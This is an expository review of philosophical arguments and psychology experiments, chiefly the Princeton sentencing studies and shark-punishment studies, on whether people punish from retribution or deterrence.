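# Do people want punishment for its own sake? The evidence on retribution and deterrence as motives

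## Why people punish: the possible motives and how they can be told apart

To punish someone is to deliberately impose a burden on them for a wrong the punisher believes they have done. Courts punish, and so do parents, employers, and players in economics experiments who pay to take money away from a cheat. Philosophers have long argued about what could justify punishment, while psychologists and economists have studied why people punish. The usual answers are that people want wrongdoers to get what they deserve, or that they want to prevent further wrongs. In most real cases the same fine or prison term does both, so the punishment alone seldom shows which motive the punisher had.

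People can want retribution even when punishment would not prevent any crime. Suppose a man steals 1,000 dollars from a shop, and soon afterwards an illness confines him to bed for good, so it is certain that he will never steal again. A court could still fine him, but nobody else would ever hear of it. The fine would not protect anyone from him or deter other thieves, yet many people feel that he should pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a harsher case. A rapist whom illness has left unable to rape again lives at leisure on a tropical island, but reports regularly to a prison to be filmed in prison clothes. The public believes that he is behind bars, so the film deters as well as a real sentence would. Many philosophers and their readers still see some reason to punish him, but experiments are needed to find out how many people share this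 intuition and whether they would act on it.

### Four motives

Retribution, or just deserts, means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong and regardless of the consequences. The classical source is Immanuel Kant. In a passage of the *Metaphysics of Morals* that Duindam reprints in *How can punishment be justified?*, Kant wrote that a court may never punish a man merely as a means to some other good, his own or society's. The court must find him punishable before anyone considers what use the punishment might have. Kant held that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison, even though no society would remain for the execution to protect. He also held that a condemned man could not save his life by volunteering for dangerous medical experiments,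 however much doctors might learn from them.

Kant was describing a duty, and he also held that nobody may inflict punishment out of hatred. Later philosophers have similarly distinguished retribution from revenge. For Robert Nozick, revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution need not involve any emotion, or involves only pleasure at justice being done. Experimenters tend to draw this distinction less strictly. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) describes the retributive motive as the aim of making those who break a norm suffer. A study that finds this aim may have found revenge. Calling the motive desert requires further evidence, above all that the punishment is in proportion to the wrong.

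Deterrence means punishing to prevent later wrongs. Special deterrence works on the offender, who does not want to be punished again. General deterrence works on other people who see what happened to him. The classical source is the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who wrote in his 1789 treatise on morals and legislation that "all punishment in itself is evil" (in the chapter *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*). He concluded that a state may use it only to prevent a greater evil. Punishment can do this by changing the offender's will, by taking away his power to offend, or by setting an example to others. Bentham thought example the most important because the people tempted to offend far outnumber the offender being punished.

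Incapacitation is punishment meant to take away the offender's power to offend again, for example by imprisoning him. *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an incapacitating sentence should last as long as the offender remains a threat, which might be a long time for a small crime and no time for a terrible one.

Bentham also noticed that victims and bystanders enjoy seeing a wrongdoer punished. He counted this satisfaction as a benefit when the punishment already served another purpose, but he opposed punishing for that satisfaction alone because he thought the pleasure never equals the wrongdoer's pain.

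The communicative motive is the wish that the offender, or others, understand that the act was wrong. A parking ticket and a criminal fine can cost the same, but only the fine expresses condemnation. People may want to send this message in order to deter. Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, report that people expect a punishment that carries a message but inflicts no loss on its target to work as well as one that inflicts a loss. But there is some evidence that people also care about the message apart from its effects. In an experiment with 1,959 participants, *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!* (2020) found that participants preferred to change the wrongdoer's beliefs, and that deterrence could not explain this preference.

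This complicates the case of the bedridden thief. He would know about his fine, so someone who wants him to pay may want him to understand what he did. To rule out that motive, the court would have to take the money from an account he does not know he has.

### Justification, motive and function

It is easy to run together what justifies punishment, what moves the person who punishes, and what punishment evolved to do.

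Philosophers ask what justifies punishment, which involves several separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with distinguishing three: why have a system of punishment at all, whom to punish, and how much. The answers can rest on different principles without contradiction. A judge may believe that criminal courts exist to prevent crime and also that each sentence should fit the offender's guilt. Her sentences would then match desert exactly, but an observer could learn little from them about what she thinks punishment is for.

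A punisher's motive is what they want from punishing, whether or not it would justify the punishment. The evolutionary function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it, which people need not have in mind. For example, the liking for sweet things presumably evolved because sugar carries energy, but people don't usually think about energy when they eat a peach, and many buy sweet drinks with no calories. Similarly, a desire to hurt wrongdoers may have spread because it deterred others, while the people who have it want only to see the wrongdoer suffer. So a motive can be intrinsic even if its function is deterrence. Biologists call the motive the proximate cause and the function the ultimate cause. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* (2022) applies this distinction to punishment, arguing that people punish because of an intuition they call a sense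 of justice, without calculating long-run benefits.

The psychologist Michael McCullough's slogan that "revenge wants deterrence", from *What Does Revenge Want?* (2015), is plausible as a claim about the function of revenge, but it would take separate evidence to show that avengers are thinking about deterrence. Krasnow et al. (2016) explicitly make a claim about function, concluding that the psychology of punishment evolved to defend the punisher's own interests. When their participants did not know how a person would treat them, they inferred it from how he had treated others, and these inferences predicted whether they punished him. When they did know, their punishment depended on how he treated them.

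Biologists disagree about whether the function of punishment is deterrence. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, point out that in laboratory games punishment often provokes retaliation and fails to make cheats cooperate. They suggest that it also evolved as a form of competition, in which the punisher gains by leaving a rival worse off, whether or not the rival then behaves better. Crockett and colleagues note that in many models of the evolution of cooperation, punishment works without deterrence, by leaving non-cooperators with fewer descendants, and the non-cooperators need not know that anyone has punished them. Punishment that cannot deter is therefore a puzzle for only some evolutionary accounts.

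### The arithmetic of deterrence

Someone who punishes to deter crime has to make a calculation that someone who punishes because offenders deserve it can skip. Let *p* be the probability that the police catch a thief, *S* the severity of the penalty and *G* the gain from the theft. A thief who weighs gains against losses will be deterred only if the expected penalty, *p* × *S*, is greater than *G*, so *S* must be greater than *G*/*p*.

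To deter the theft of 1,000 dollars, a fine has to exceed 2,000 dollars in a town where the police catch half of all thieves, and 10,000 in a town where they catch one in ten. (This assumes that the thief keeps the money. If he must return it, the fines need only exceed 1,000 and 9,000.) A fine meant to fit the wrong would be the same in both towns, because the theft is the same. If that fine is 3,000 dollars, the expected penalty is 1,500 in the first town, which happens to be enough to deter, but only 300 in the second, which is less than the thief gains.

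Bentham stated the same rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). The punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and it must increase as it becomes less certain or more delayed. Where the crime suggests a habit, the punishment should also cover the earlier offences that went undetected. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) gives as a probable example the hanging of paupers for petty theft in eighteenth-century Britain, where the low chance of catching a thief explains the penalty better than the harm he did.

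Real offenders often have little idea of the odds of being caught or of the penalty, and criminologists have found that the certainty of being caught deters more than severity does. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set fines by this formula, but it matters less for the study of motives, because a punisher may believe in deterrence whether or not it works. Still, someone who thinks that thieves respond to the risk of arrest and ignore the size of the fine would have no reason to raise the fine when arrests become rare, so he would look like a retributivist even if his motive were deterrence.

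### How experiments separate the motives

Carlsmith and his colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking people why they punish. People shown a list of justifications for punishment tend to agree with all of them, since they all sound respectable. People are also sometimes unaware of what led them to a decision, and afterwards pick a reason that seems plausible. The form of the penalty is no better a guide to motive. Exile was once a sign that people wanted to keep an offender away, but a prison term can serve retribution, deterrence and incapacitation at once.

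Experimenters therefore change a factor that matters to only one motive and see whether the punishment changes. Carlsmith and colleagues had participants read short descriptions of crimes and recommend sentences. To test for desert, they varied how bad the act was or what excuse the offender had, and to test for deterrence, they varied how easily such crimes are detected or how much publicity the sentence would get. They first checked that ordinary people connected these factors with the motives. Of 117 Princeton students, 76 per cent assigned the magnitude of the harm to just deserts and 68 per cent assigned the detection rate to deterrence. The researchers deliberately left out remorse because it makes an offender seem both less blameworthy and less likely to reoffend, so a lighter sentence for a remorseful thief would fit either motive. *What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?*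 (2022) uses the same contrast, between the severity of the offence and the visibility of the punishment.

In this test, sensitivity to the magnitude of harm is weaker evidence of motive than indifference to detection and publicity. Carlsmith and his colleagues treat the magnitude of harm as a mark of desert, but Bentham also wanted punishment to rise with harm, for reasons of deterrence. He thought that preventing a greater harm justifies a heavier punishment, and that someone who is going to commit some crime anyway should have a reason to choose the lesser one. Participants who punish murderers more than thieves could therefore be motivated by either desert or deterrence. Indifference to detection and publicity is harder to reconcile with deterrence, provided that participants noticed these factors and understood why they matter.

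Another approach is to remove any benefit from punishing. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues (2013), in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound*, objected that in earlier studies the target could expect to find out about the punishment, so the punisher might have wanted to send him a message. In one of their games, a player called B can cut another player's payment, and the participant can then deduct tokens from B. In one version, B knows he is due 10 tokens and will notice if some are missing. In the other, the researchers told participants that B doesn't know he is due any tokens, so a deduction can neither teach him anything nor deter him.

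This is hidden punishment: punishment that lowers the target's payoff without his ever learning of it. It has a weakness of its own, since a participant who dislikes unequal payoffs might make the deduction simply to even things out. Crockett and colleagues added a control for this. In their game a trustee receives money from other players and can return a fair share or nothing. Sometimes a computer makes that choice for him, so that the payoffs are the same and nobody has done wrong. Each motive then predicts a different pattern:

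| Would the punisher punish unfair returns more than fair ones? | The trustee chose and learns of the punishment | The trustee chose and never learns of it | A computer chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes | No | No |
| Retribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spite or dislike of unequal payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A real person can have several of these motives at once, so experimenters look at how much punishment remains in each column. All such designs also depend on participants believing the set-up, and someone who reads that a thief will never steal again may doubt it.

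### Three readings of punishment that ignores deterrence

Even if people go on punishing when doing so can have no useful effect, their desire to punish could be of at least three kinds.

People may want the wrongdoer to suffer for its own sake, much as they want their friends to be happy. Philosophers call this an intrinsic desire, and the thing desired a terminal value. Proof that fining the bedridden thief prevents nothing would not weaken this desire, because it does not depend on prevention.

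People may instead be following a heuristic, a simple rule that usually serves a goal and that they follow even where it does not. In ordinary life, wrongdoers can offend again and neighbours hear about punishments, so the rule "Punish wrongdoers, and punish worse wrongs more severely" prevents a good deal of trouble without anyone calculating the consequences. Someone who has absorbed the rule might apply it to the thief even if doing so serves no purpose, as a driver might signal on an empty road. Raihani and Bshary describe a related but contested evolutionary explanation, that people punish strangers in anonymous games because the laboratory does not match the surroundings in which human psychology evolved.

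The remaining possibility is an instrumental desire, meaning that people want the punishment because they believe it will bring about something else they want. That belief may be mistaken, perhaps because they doubt that the illness is permanent or suspect that others will find out. Or the belief may be correct, and the goal may be one the experimenter did not think of, such as looking trustworthy to onlookers, communicating a message, or bringing down a rival. A person may want the thief to understand the message for its own sake, but the fine is then still only a means to that understanding.

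The readings differ in what would make the desire to punish go away. Better information should remove a desire that rests on a mistake, and an easier way to reach the real goal should remove one that serves reputation or communication. Which reading is right therefore matters for idealization, the attempt to work out what people would value if they knew more and had reflected longer. A terminal value and a heuristic are the hardest to tell apart, because both lead to the same fine for the bedridden thief. If the desire is a heuristic and the person cares about the goal behind it, he could make an exception when he sees that the rule no longer serves that goal. But if selection favoured the rule because it aided prevention, and he never cared about prevention himself, he has no reason to make the exception, and it is hard to say how his rule differs from a terminal value.

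## Sentencing experiments that vary severity and deterrence

Policy capturing is a way to find out what affects a person's decisions without asking them. For example, a researcher can show a bank manager loan applications that differ in income, age and debts, and see which differences change her answer. If she turns down older applicants whose finances are just as good, those decisions are better evidence of how she decides than her assurance that age doesn't matter. Carlsmith and colleagues used this method when they varied the facts of a crime to see which changes affected the sentence.

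Inferring motives from sentences depends on the sorting task, in which 117 students matched facts about a crime to motives. The facts included the magnitude of harm, the detection rate, extenuating circumstances, which 69 per cent assigned to just deserts, and publicity, which 76 per cent assigned to deterrence. Five fillers, such as the offender's age, belonged to neither motive. On average, 72 per cent of the students put the four relevant facts where the researchers expected. But they had to put each fact in a single category, so a student who thought harm mattered to both motives could not say so.

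### The Princeton experiments

In Study 1, 336 Princeton students each read about one offender. Some read about James, a shop clerk who skimmed $5,600 from the business over eight months to pay for nights out and football bets. Others read about Ralph, who owned a chain of dry cleaners. He knew that his used chemicals raised the risk of cancer, but he still dumped about every third load in fields where the chemicals could seep into drinking wells. The researchers told half of the students that the crime was easy to detect and the other half that it was very difficult to detect.

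A second version kept the crime the same but varied the motive. A corporate executive embezzled money from currency conversions, either to help badly paid workers in the company's overseas factories or to pay off gambling debts. The third version used James and Ralph again but varied publicity instead of detection. Either a major newspaper would print a feature about the sentence, or hardly anyone would hear of it.

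If the students were punishing in order to deter, the bottom row of this table should be clearly higher than the top one. It gives their average recommendations, on a scale from 1 (not at all severe) to 7 (extremely severe):

| | Less blameworthy offender | More blameworthy offender |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect, or little publicity | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Hard to detect, or wide publicity | 4.17 | 5.46 |

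Blameworthiness raised the punishment by about 1.3 points and explained 26 per cent of the variation in the students' answers. In prison time, the less blameworthy offenders got several months and the more blameworthy got slightly more than a year. The deterrence facts raised the punishment by about 0.1 points, which could have been due to chance and would do almost nothing to offset a low probability of arrest.

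The students may have skimmed past the line about detection. The researchers didn't check, because they thought it would seem nonsensical to ask people how hard a crime was to detect moments after telling them it was very hard. They had only indirect evidence that students had noticed the line. The 87 students whose stated views favoured deterrence paid slightly more attention to the deterrence facts than the 116 who favoured desert, but the difference was borderline significant and explained only 2 per cent of the variation.

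In Study 2, 329 students read cases that combined the earlier contrasts. The worse offender dumped toxic waste for personal profit, and the milder one embezzled to benefit underpaid workers. In the high-deterrence cases the crime was extremely hard to detect and likely to get wide press coverage; in the low-deterrence cases it was easy to detect and would get little coverage. This time the students also rated both factors on 7-point scales. Difficulty of detection averaged 5.6 in the high-deterrence cases and 2.8 in the low, and expected publicity averaged 5.4 and 2.3, so the students had plainly taken the information in. It still made no difference to their sentences. Blameworthiness raised the average sentence from 2.9 to 5.0 on the sentencing scale, or from three or four weeks in jail to a year, and explained 39 per cent of the variation. Study 3, with 351 more students, produced the same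 pattern of sentences.

Carlsmith and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of equations that estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Three of the readers' responses independently predicted a heavier punishment: judging the offence serious (standardised weight 0.27), judging that the offender had no moral excuse (0.31), and feeling morally outraged (0.30). The link between seriousness and punishment fell from 0.71 to 0.36 when the researchers held outrage constant, so about half of the influence of seriousness passed through outrage. The model had no path from detection or publicity to the sentence.

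The model fits the data well, but its causal order is partly an assumption because the researchers measured outrage with a question in the same survey and did not manipulate it. Outrage is also as consistent with wanting revenge as with wanting offenders to get what they deserve.

### One offender at a time

Each student sentenced only one offender, which may have biased the experiments toward desert. Most people have a rough idea of how serious toxic dumping is compared with stealing from a till. They have much less idea how easy it is to detect an average embezzlement, or how many months a low detection rate should add to a sentence. Students could therefore have noticed the detection rate without knowing how to use it.

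In a smaller experiment, Carlsmith and colleagues asked 138 students to set a punishment for the toxic dumping and then told them what had changed in the ten years since legislators wrote the law. The harm from such dumping had either stayed the same or grown, and the crime had either stayed as common or become more frequent. When the harm had grown, 21 per cent more of the students raised their sentence. When the crime had become more frequent, only 5 per cent more did so, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers were surprised that the news about frequency didn't matter.

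They suggest an explanation that would allow for people caring a good deal about deterrence. People may think about deterrence when they set the penalty for a type of crime, but about desert when they sentence a particular offender. Giving this man extra months because other people have started committing the same crime may seem unfair, like changing the rules after the fact. The same explanation could apply to the publicity experiment, since the newspaper picked cases more or less at random and any increase for deterrence would have fallen on whoever it happened to pick. The researchers didn't test this idea. If it is right, the sentences show a limit on what people will do to an individual for the sake of prevention, rather than indifference to prevention.

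Incapacitation is a simpler test because participants don't have to calculate odds. In *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) had 54 students sentence ten offenders each, so that every student could compare cases. According to *Are we innate retributivists?* (2014), a review of this research, the crimes ranged from petty theft to assassination, and the offenders differed in their criminal history and likelihood of reoffending. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the crime, but the likelihood of reoffending did not affect them. The students later judged the same cases again after reading an explanation of each theory. They found the retributive perspective easier to adopt, and even when told to ignore desert, they still gave some weight to the seriousness of the crime. A sample of 54 could miss a modest effect of dangerousness,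 but is unlikely to miss one as large as the effect of seriousness.

The one exception came in a second experiment, with 83 students, in which Darley and colleagues included an offender whose violence was due to a brain tumour. The students wanted to confine this man to prevent future harm, so they understood incapacitation and were willing to use it. They did so when the offender didn't fit the usual picture of someone who means to do wrong, which is also when a retributivist has no ground for punishing. It is doubtful whether confining such a man is punishment; it may be closer to quarantine.

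### Everyday offences and other populations

Princeton students with an average age of 20 are an unusual group. Carlsmith and colleagues argued, plausibly but speculatively, that such educated people should be more inclined than the general public to reason about deterrence, so if the students ignore it, others will too.

*What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* examined the question among 308 adults in the United Kingdom, with an average age of 47, using offences that never reach a court. Participants read about someone who caused slight or severe damage at a party, where few or many other guests could see how the participant reacted. They then rated how much the offender should be punished, and how inclined they would be to confront him (for instance, by insulting him to his face) or to act behind his back by gossiping about him or shutting him out.

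The researchers expected confrontation and gossip to serve different motives. They predicted that severity would drive confrontation, because a person can fit an insult to the size of the wrong but can't control how far gossip will spread. They predicted that an audience would drive gossip, because others learn from gossip what the group won't tolerate. The results supported neither prediction. Severe damage raised the inclination to confront from 2.04 to 2.65 on a 7-point scale, and the inclination to punish indirectly by almost the same amount, from 3.41 to 4.04. The number of guests affected neither. People much preferred indirect punishment to confrontation, however severe the damage was.

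The null result for the audience is very weak evidence, because participants in the many-guests condition rated their reaction as no more observable than the others did (3.29 against 3.49). The experiment therefore replicates only the severity half of the Princeton finding, and with a smaller effect. Severity explained 8 per cent of the variation in overall punishment, against 26 per cent in the original. The materials probably account for part of that difference, since the British participants rated the severe offence only about 0.7 points worse than the slight one, compared with a gap of 1.7 points in perceived seriousness in Princeton's Study 1.

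Most other evidence also comes from Western countries. *Are we innate retributivists?* mentions a comparison of Americans, Canadians and Germans that found minimal differences between individuals. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) compares a small-scale society with a Western sample, and reports that retributive feelings in both follow considerations of deterrence and compensation. This is some evidence against the claim that desert alone motivates people, but weaker evidence against the claim that they want retribution for its own sake. The paper starts from the theory that retributive feelings evolved to deter. If they did, they could respond to facts that matter for deterrence even in someone who never thinks about deterrence.

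### Severity matters to deterrence too

The most damaging criticism of the Princeton experiments concerns the sorting task on which they rest. Goodwin and Benforado (2014), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, repeated it without the forced choice. They asked 121 Americans to rate how important various facts are when the aim of punishment is retribution, and separately how important they are when the aim is general deterrence, from 1 to 5:

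| Fact about the crime | Importance for retribution | Importance for general deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | 4.43 | 4.46 |
| Offender's motivation | 3.81 | 3.67 |
| Frequency of the crime | 3.28 | 3.52 |
| Detection rate | 2.85 | 3.27 |
| Publicity | 2.53 | 2.91 |

Participants thought that harm and motivation each mattered about as much to deterrence as to retribution. For deterrence, they rated harm highest, well above detection and publicity. An ordinary person who wanted only to deter would therefore look mainly at how much harm the crime did, and her sentences would resemble those of the Princeton students. The large effect of severity doesn't show which motive the students had. Detection's lack of effect on their sentences is still some evidence against deterrence, because people rated detection as more relevant to deterrence than to retribution. But that evidence is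 weaker than it would be if people regarded detection as central to deterrence. When Carlsmith and colleagues asked some of the students in Study 2 to sentence as deterrence theorists, those students raised the punishment whatever the circumstances.

Carlsmith and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They replied that seriousness has no place in a pure theory of deterrence, which would punish murder lightly in a country where murder was rare. That is hard to reconcile with Bentham, who wanted heavier penalties for more harmful crimes, and besides, the experiments are about what ordinary people think deterrence requires. Their better reply came from the version of Study 1 about a corporate executive. Everyone read about the same crime, but the average punishment was 3.7 when the executive gave the money to poor workers and 4.5 when he spent it on gambling debts. Still, someone worried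 about future crime might think a gambler in debt to loan sharks was more likely to steal again.

Rehren and Zisman (2022), in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, relied on a similar division of facts in a British experiment on the information people ask for before they punish. They reply that Goodwin and Benforado somewhat overstate their case, but accept that the worry is important and recommend methods that don't depend on the division. They add that working out a sentence from a detection rate takes several steps of reasoning, while working one out from the harm done takes hardly any. People might therefore neglect facts about deterrence because their relevance is less obvious, whatever they want punishment to achieve.

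Other American experiments suggest that practical considerations influence people's judgments of desert. *Putting Desert in Its Place* (Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein 2013) reports seven studies designed to test the proposal that criminal law should follow the public's sense of what offenders deserve, which was developed chiefly by Paul Robinson, a co-author of the Princeton experiments. People largely agreed on which crimes are worse, but this agreement rested as much on utilitarian considerations as on desert. Learning about a plausible treatment programme changed their views of what an offender deserved. Except for the most serious crimes, they were willing to depart from desert if they believed something else would prevent further offences. A treatment programme may be easier to take into account than a detection rate because it is a visible way to prevent crime and doesn't require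 making an offender suffer more on the basis of a statistic.

### Punishing animals

Goodwin and Benforado's own solution was to study the punishment of animals, which can't deter anyone. In 1386, for example, a court in Falaise, France, sentenced a sow that had bitten a child's face and arms to matching injuries on its head and forelegs, followed by death. When Goodwin and Benforado asked 204 people whether killing a shark that had attacked a human would discourage other sharks, the average agreement was 1.46 on a 9-point scale. Animals also can't understand condemnation, and a dead one can't learn from its punishment, so the main alternative to retribution is incapacitation.

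In the first of these experiments, 253 participants read about attacks by a shark, a bull, a pit bull and, for comparison, a political activist with a bomb. The attack destroyed property or killed a German shepherd, a 53-year-old homeless man or a 10-year-old girl. The greater the loss, the more people wanted the attacker put to death and thought it deserved to die. Danger can't easily explain this, because a girl is easier to kill than a grown man, so a shark that kills a girl has shown less of a threat than one that kills a man. Some participants still rated the killers of the more valued victims as more dangerous. When the researchers adjusted for those ratings, the pattern remained for all four attackers and was about as strong for the human (a rank correlation of 0.22) as for the shark (0.18).

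In a second experiment, 153 students rated how much two nearly identical sharks deserved to be killed, one that had killed the victim and one that hadn't. On a 9-point scale, ratings averaged 3.64 for the shark that had killed the victim and 1.70 for the other. If people only wanted to remove a dangerous animal, the two ratings should have been about the same.

The strictest tests ruled out incapacitation as a motive, because the authorities had already decided to kill the captured shark. In one, 407 participants said how painful its death should be and how much of a scarce anaesthetic it should get. They accepted more pain for the guilty shark than for the innocent one (2.75 against 1.74). In the last experiment, 500 people read about a shark that had killed either a girl or an undetected child abuser, and they accepted more pain for the shark that had killed the girl. In both experiments,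 participants' wish to avenge the victim or make amends, together with how much they blamed the shark, statistically explained the difference, while their concern about danger did not. This explanation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a question about the importance of avenging a girl's death is so close to one about how painful the shark's death should be that a correlation between the answers is unsurprising.

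Goodwin and Benforado considered whether participants were only expressing sympathy for the victim. Sympathy might explain why people want more punishment for a girl's death than for a dog's, but not why they treat guilty and innocent sharks differently when the victim is the same. That difference is the best evidence in this group of studies that people can want punishment where it prevents nothing. It shows less about how strong the wish is. Average ratings were mostly below the middle of the scale, and the researchers describe the retributive feeling towards animals as possibly low-level and probably implicit.

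It is also odd to treat the wish to hurt a shark as evidence of a settled value, since people presumably don't believe that a shark can tell right from wrong. Goodwin and Benforado suspect that after a terrible event people still attribute enough purpose to the animal to make it seem a fitting target, though they didn't test this. If they are right, the wish to hurt the shark depends partly on a mistake about its mind, and people who saw the mistake might stop wanting the shark to suffer while still wanting human wrongdoers to suffer.

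## Stated reasons, information sought and sentences given

When people say what punishment is for, they usually mention preventing crime. In the surveys that Carlsmith and colleagues review, people asked to justify the death penalty cited deterrence more often than any other reason. Yet in the same researchers' own studies, facts about deterrence hardly affected the sentences that students recommended. People may not know their own motives, or a question about the purpose of punishment may be too different from a question about one offender's sentence for the answers to be comparable.

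### Preventing crimes and punishing criminals

In Study 3 of the Princeton experiments, Carlsmith and colleagues put both kinds of question to the same 351 students. They read about a company that had discovered an embezzlement but hadn't yet identified the culprit. The money was going either to underpaid workers in overseas factories or to an offshore gambling account, and the crime was either easy or difficult to detect. The students first said how much the company should spend on catching the culprit and how much on preventing similar crimes, on scales where 4 meant a normal amount and 7 the most it could afford. They then learned that the embezzler was in custody and recommended a sentence.

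The students favoured prevention, giving it an average of 5.5, against 4.2 for catching the culprit. But their sentences depended only on what the offender deserved. Sentences rose from 5.3 to 6.7 on the sentencing scale when the money went on gambling, and were the same whether the crime was easy or hard to detect. Difficulty of detection didn't raise the prevention budget either, although the gambling motive raised it slightly.

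The paper's abstract contrasts these sentences with "strongly stated preferences for deterrence theory", but that phrase overstates what the students said. When the researchers described the two philosophies and asked the students how strongly they supported each, they supported desert slightly more, rating it 5.4 out of 7 against 4.7 for deterrence. They favoured prevention only on the budget question, which wasn't about punishment. A company can prevent embezzlement with better audits, so a student could consistently want more audits and also want the embezzler to get what he deserves. Catching him is also as necessary for deterrence as it is for retribution.

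The students' descriptions of themselves were also somewhat related to their sentences. The 102 who leaned towards deterrence responded a little more to the detection rate, and a little less to the motive, than the 85 who leaned towards desert.

An exercise in Study 2 shows what people think deterrence requires. After 96 students had sentenced an offender in their own way, the researchers explained the theories of desert and deterrence and asked for a new sentence based on each. The explanation of deterrence included the rule that offences with a low risk of arrest need heavier punishments. The average sentence was 3.8 at first, 3.7 when the students sentenced by desert and 4.8 when they sentenced to deter.

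Carlsmith and colleagues infer from the closeness of the first two averages that desert is people's default. That is reasonable, though someone who has just chosen a sentence presumably thinks it fair and has little reason to change it when asked what the offender deserves. The increase to 4.8 is better evidence that deterrence wasn't the students' only initial aim, since they would otherwise have had no reason to add a point.

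But they raised their sentences whether the crime was easy or hard to detect, although they had just read the rule. They seem to have taken deterrence to mean simply that harsher sentences prevent more crime. This weakens the main argument of the Princeton experiments, because people who ignore the detection rate may still want to deter crime.

### Laws that people support until they see them applied

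*On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) reports two further studies with nationally representative samples. In the first, 133 people punished offenders in a retributive pattern, but the reasons they gave had no reliable connection with how retributively they had punished. The same mismatch appears in games played for real money. In the second, 125 people rated laws based on deterrence as fair in the abstract but often rejected the results when they saw the laws applied.

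The study's materials describe two school drug policies. Under one, the school expels any pupil who breaks the rules, whatever the drug or the amount, to send a clear message. Under the other, the punishment depends on how serious the offence is. Selling drugs leads to expulsion, but having a marijuana pipe might lead only to suspension.

The first policy is a crude form of deterrence. A pupil caught with a pipe faces the same penalty as a dealer, so he has less reason to avoid dealing. Bentham wanted graded penalties for this reason. *On Justifying Punishment* argues that a believer in deterrence needn't worry about punishing small offences too heavily, because the threat will prevent them. Draco, who decreed death for almost every crime in the seventh century BC, may have expected never to carry out the sentence. But no threat works perfectly, and a pupil expelled over a pipe is a case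 where it failed. Someone who called the policy fair may not have imagined that pupil. Her change of mind would then show a lack of foresight, not that she had misunderstood her own motives. The first study is better evidence that people misunderstand their motives.

An experiment on torture, described in Nieman Watchdog, found a similar mismatch. People who defend torture usually say that it can produce vital information. Participants read about a suspect called Farid and chose how harshly to interrogate him, from mild questioning to waterboarding. Their choices depended closely on his past wrongdoing and hardly at all on how likely he was to know anything useful. The choices also correlated strongly (0.65) with how severely participants wanted to punish him. Participants needed no arithmetic to see that torturing a man who knows nothing will yield no information, so a failure to see which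 facts mattered is a less plausible explanation here than it is for the Princeton sentences.

### What people ask to know

Researchers can also tell people almost nothing about a crime and see what they ask. Carlsmith (2006) used this method in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*. As Jarrett (2006) describes it in *An eye for an eye…*, 42 students imagined deciding an offender's punishment and could choose a category of information five times. Some categories were relevant to retribution (such as how much harm the offender had done), others to incapacitation (such as his likelihood of reoffending) or deterrence (such as publicity). The students were more likely to choose retributive information first, and those who chose it were more confident in their sentences. In a further experiment, the students received a random selection of information, and those who got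 retributive facts again tended to be more confident. Because the selection was random, this link is unlikely to arise only because confident people prefer retributive facts.

Keller, Oswald, Stucki and colleagues (2010), in *A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye*, scored these choices by their order, from 5 points for a participant's first choice down to 1 for the fifth. Someone whose first, third and fourth choices concern retribution gives it 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points, and the other two choices give 5 points to other motives. In three online studies in Western Europe, with 73, 78 and 54 participants, the researchers changed the original procedure to make the test stricter. The changes strongly affected the overall pattern, but retribution came first in all three studies, so its rank is more reliable than the size of its lead.

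Rehren and Zisman repeated the task with 342 British adults. Each participant was to punish someone guilty of one of five crimes, including blackmail, arson and murder, and could ask for five of twelve facts. Four facts related to each motive, so a person choosing at random would score 5 for each on average. Some participants received an additional instruction to think carefully before every choice. The average scores were:

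| Motive to which the facts relate | No extra instruction | Told to think carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | 9.18 | 8.86 |
| Incapacitation | 5.57 | 5.88 |
| Deterrence | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The participants had almost no interest in deterrence. Anyone who asked for a fact about it gave it at least 1 point, so its average of 0.25 means that at most a quarter of them asked for one. They were much more interested in whether the offender was dangerous. Facts about incapacitation received over a third of the points, slightly more than they would have received by chance. This is surprising because the likelihood of reoffending did not affect sentences in the experiment by Darley and colleagues. People may want to know whether an offender is dangerous but make little use of the answer when they choose a sentence.

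Retribution's high score is ambiguous in the same way as the effect of severity in the Princeton experiments, because harm and intent matter to deterrence too. It is also natural to ask what a person has done before asking whether he will do it again, and the scoring gives most weight to the question asked first.

### Is retribution the quick answer?

In 2008 Carlsmith and Darley proposed a dual-process model to explain why people cite prevention as a reason for punishment but punish according to what the offender deserves. According to the model, hearing about a crime triggers a fast, automatic judgment of what the offender deserves. Considering the benefits of punishment takes slow, deliberate reasoning, which can override the first judgment but rarely does. If the model is right, people who reflect longer should care less about desert and more about consequences, as they would if retribution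 were only a heuristic.

Several findings seem to support the model. People who enjoy thinking hard tend to be less punitive, and people punish more severely when a second mental task distracts them and less severely when they think carefully. But Rehren and Zisman point out that these studies measured only how much people punished. Careful thought might make people more lenient without making them think about consequences. The Princeton students became harsher when they tried to deter, so milder sentences are little evidence that people have started thinking about deterrence.

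The instruction to think carefully tested the model more directly, because under the model it should have lowered the retribution score and raised the other two. The table shows only small differences, all of which could be due to chance. Participants who took longer of their own accord didn't ask for different facts either, as the correlations between time taken and the three scores were all between -0.03 and 0.03.

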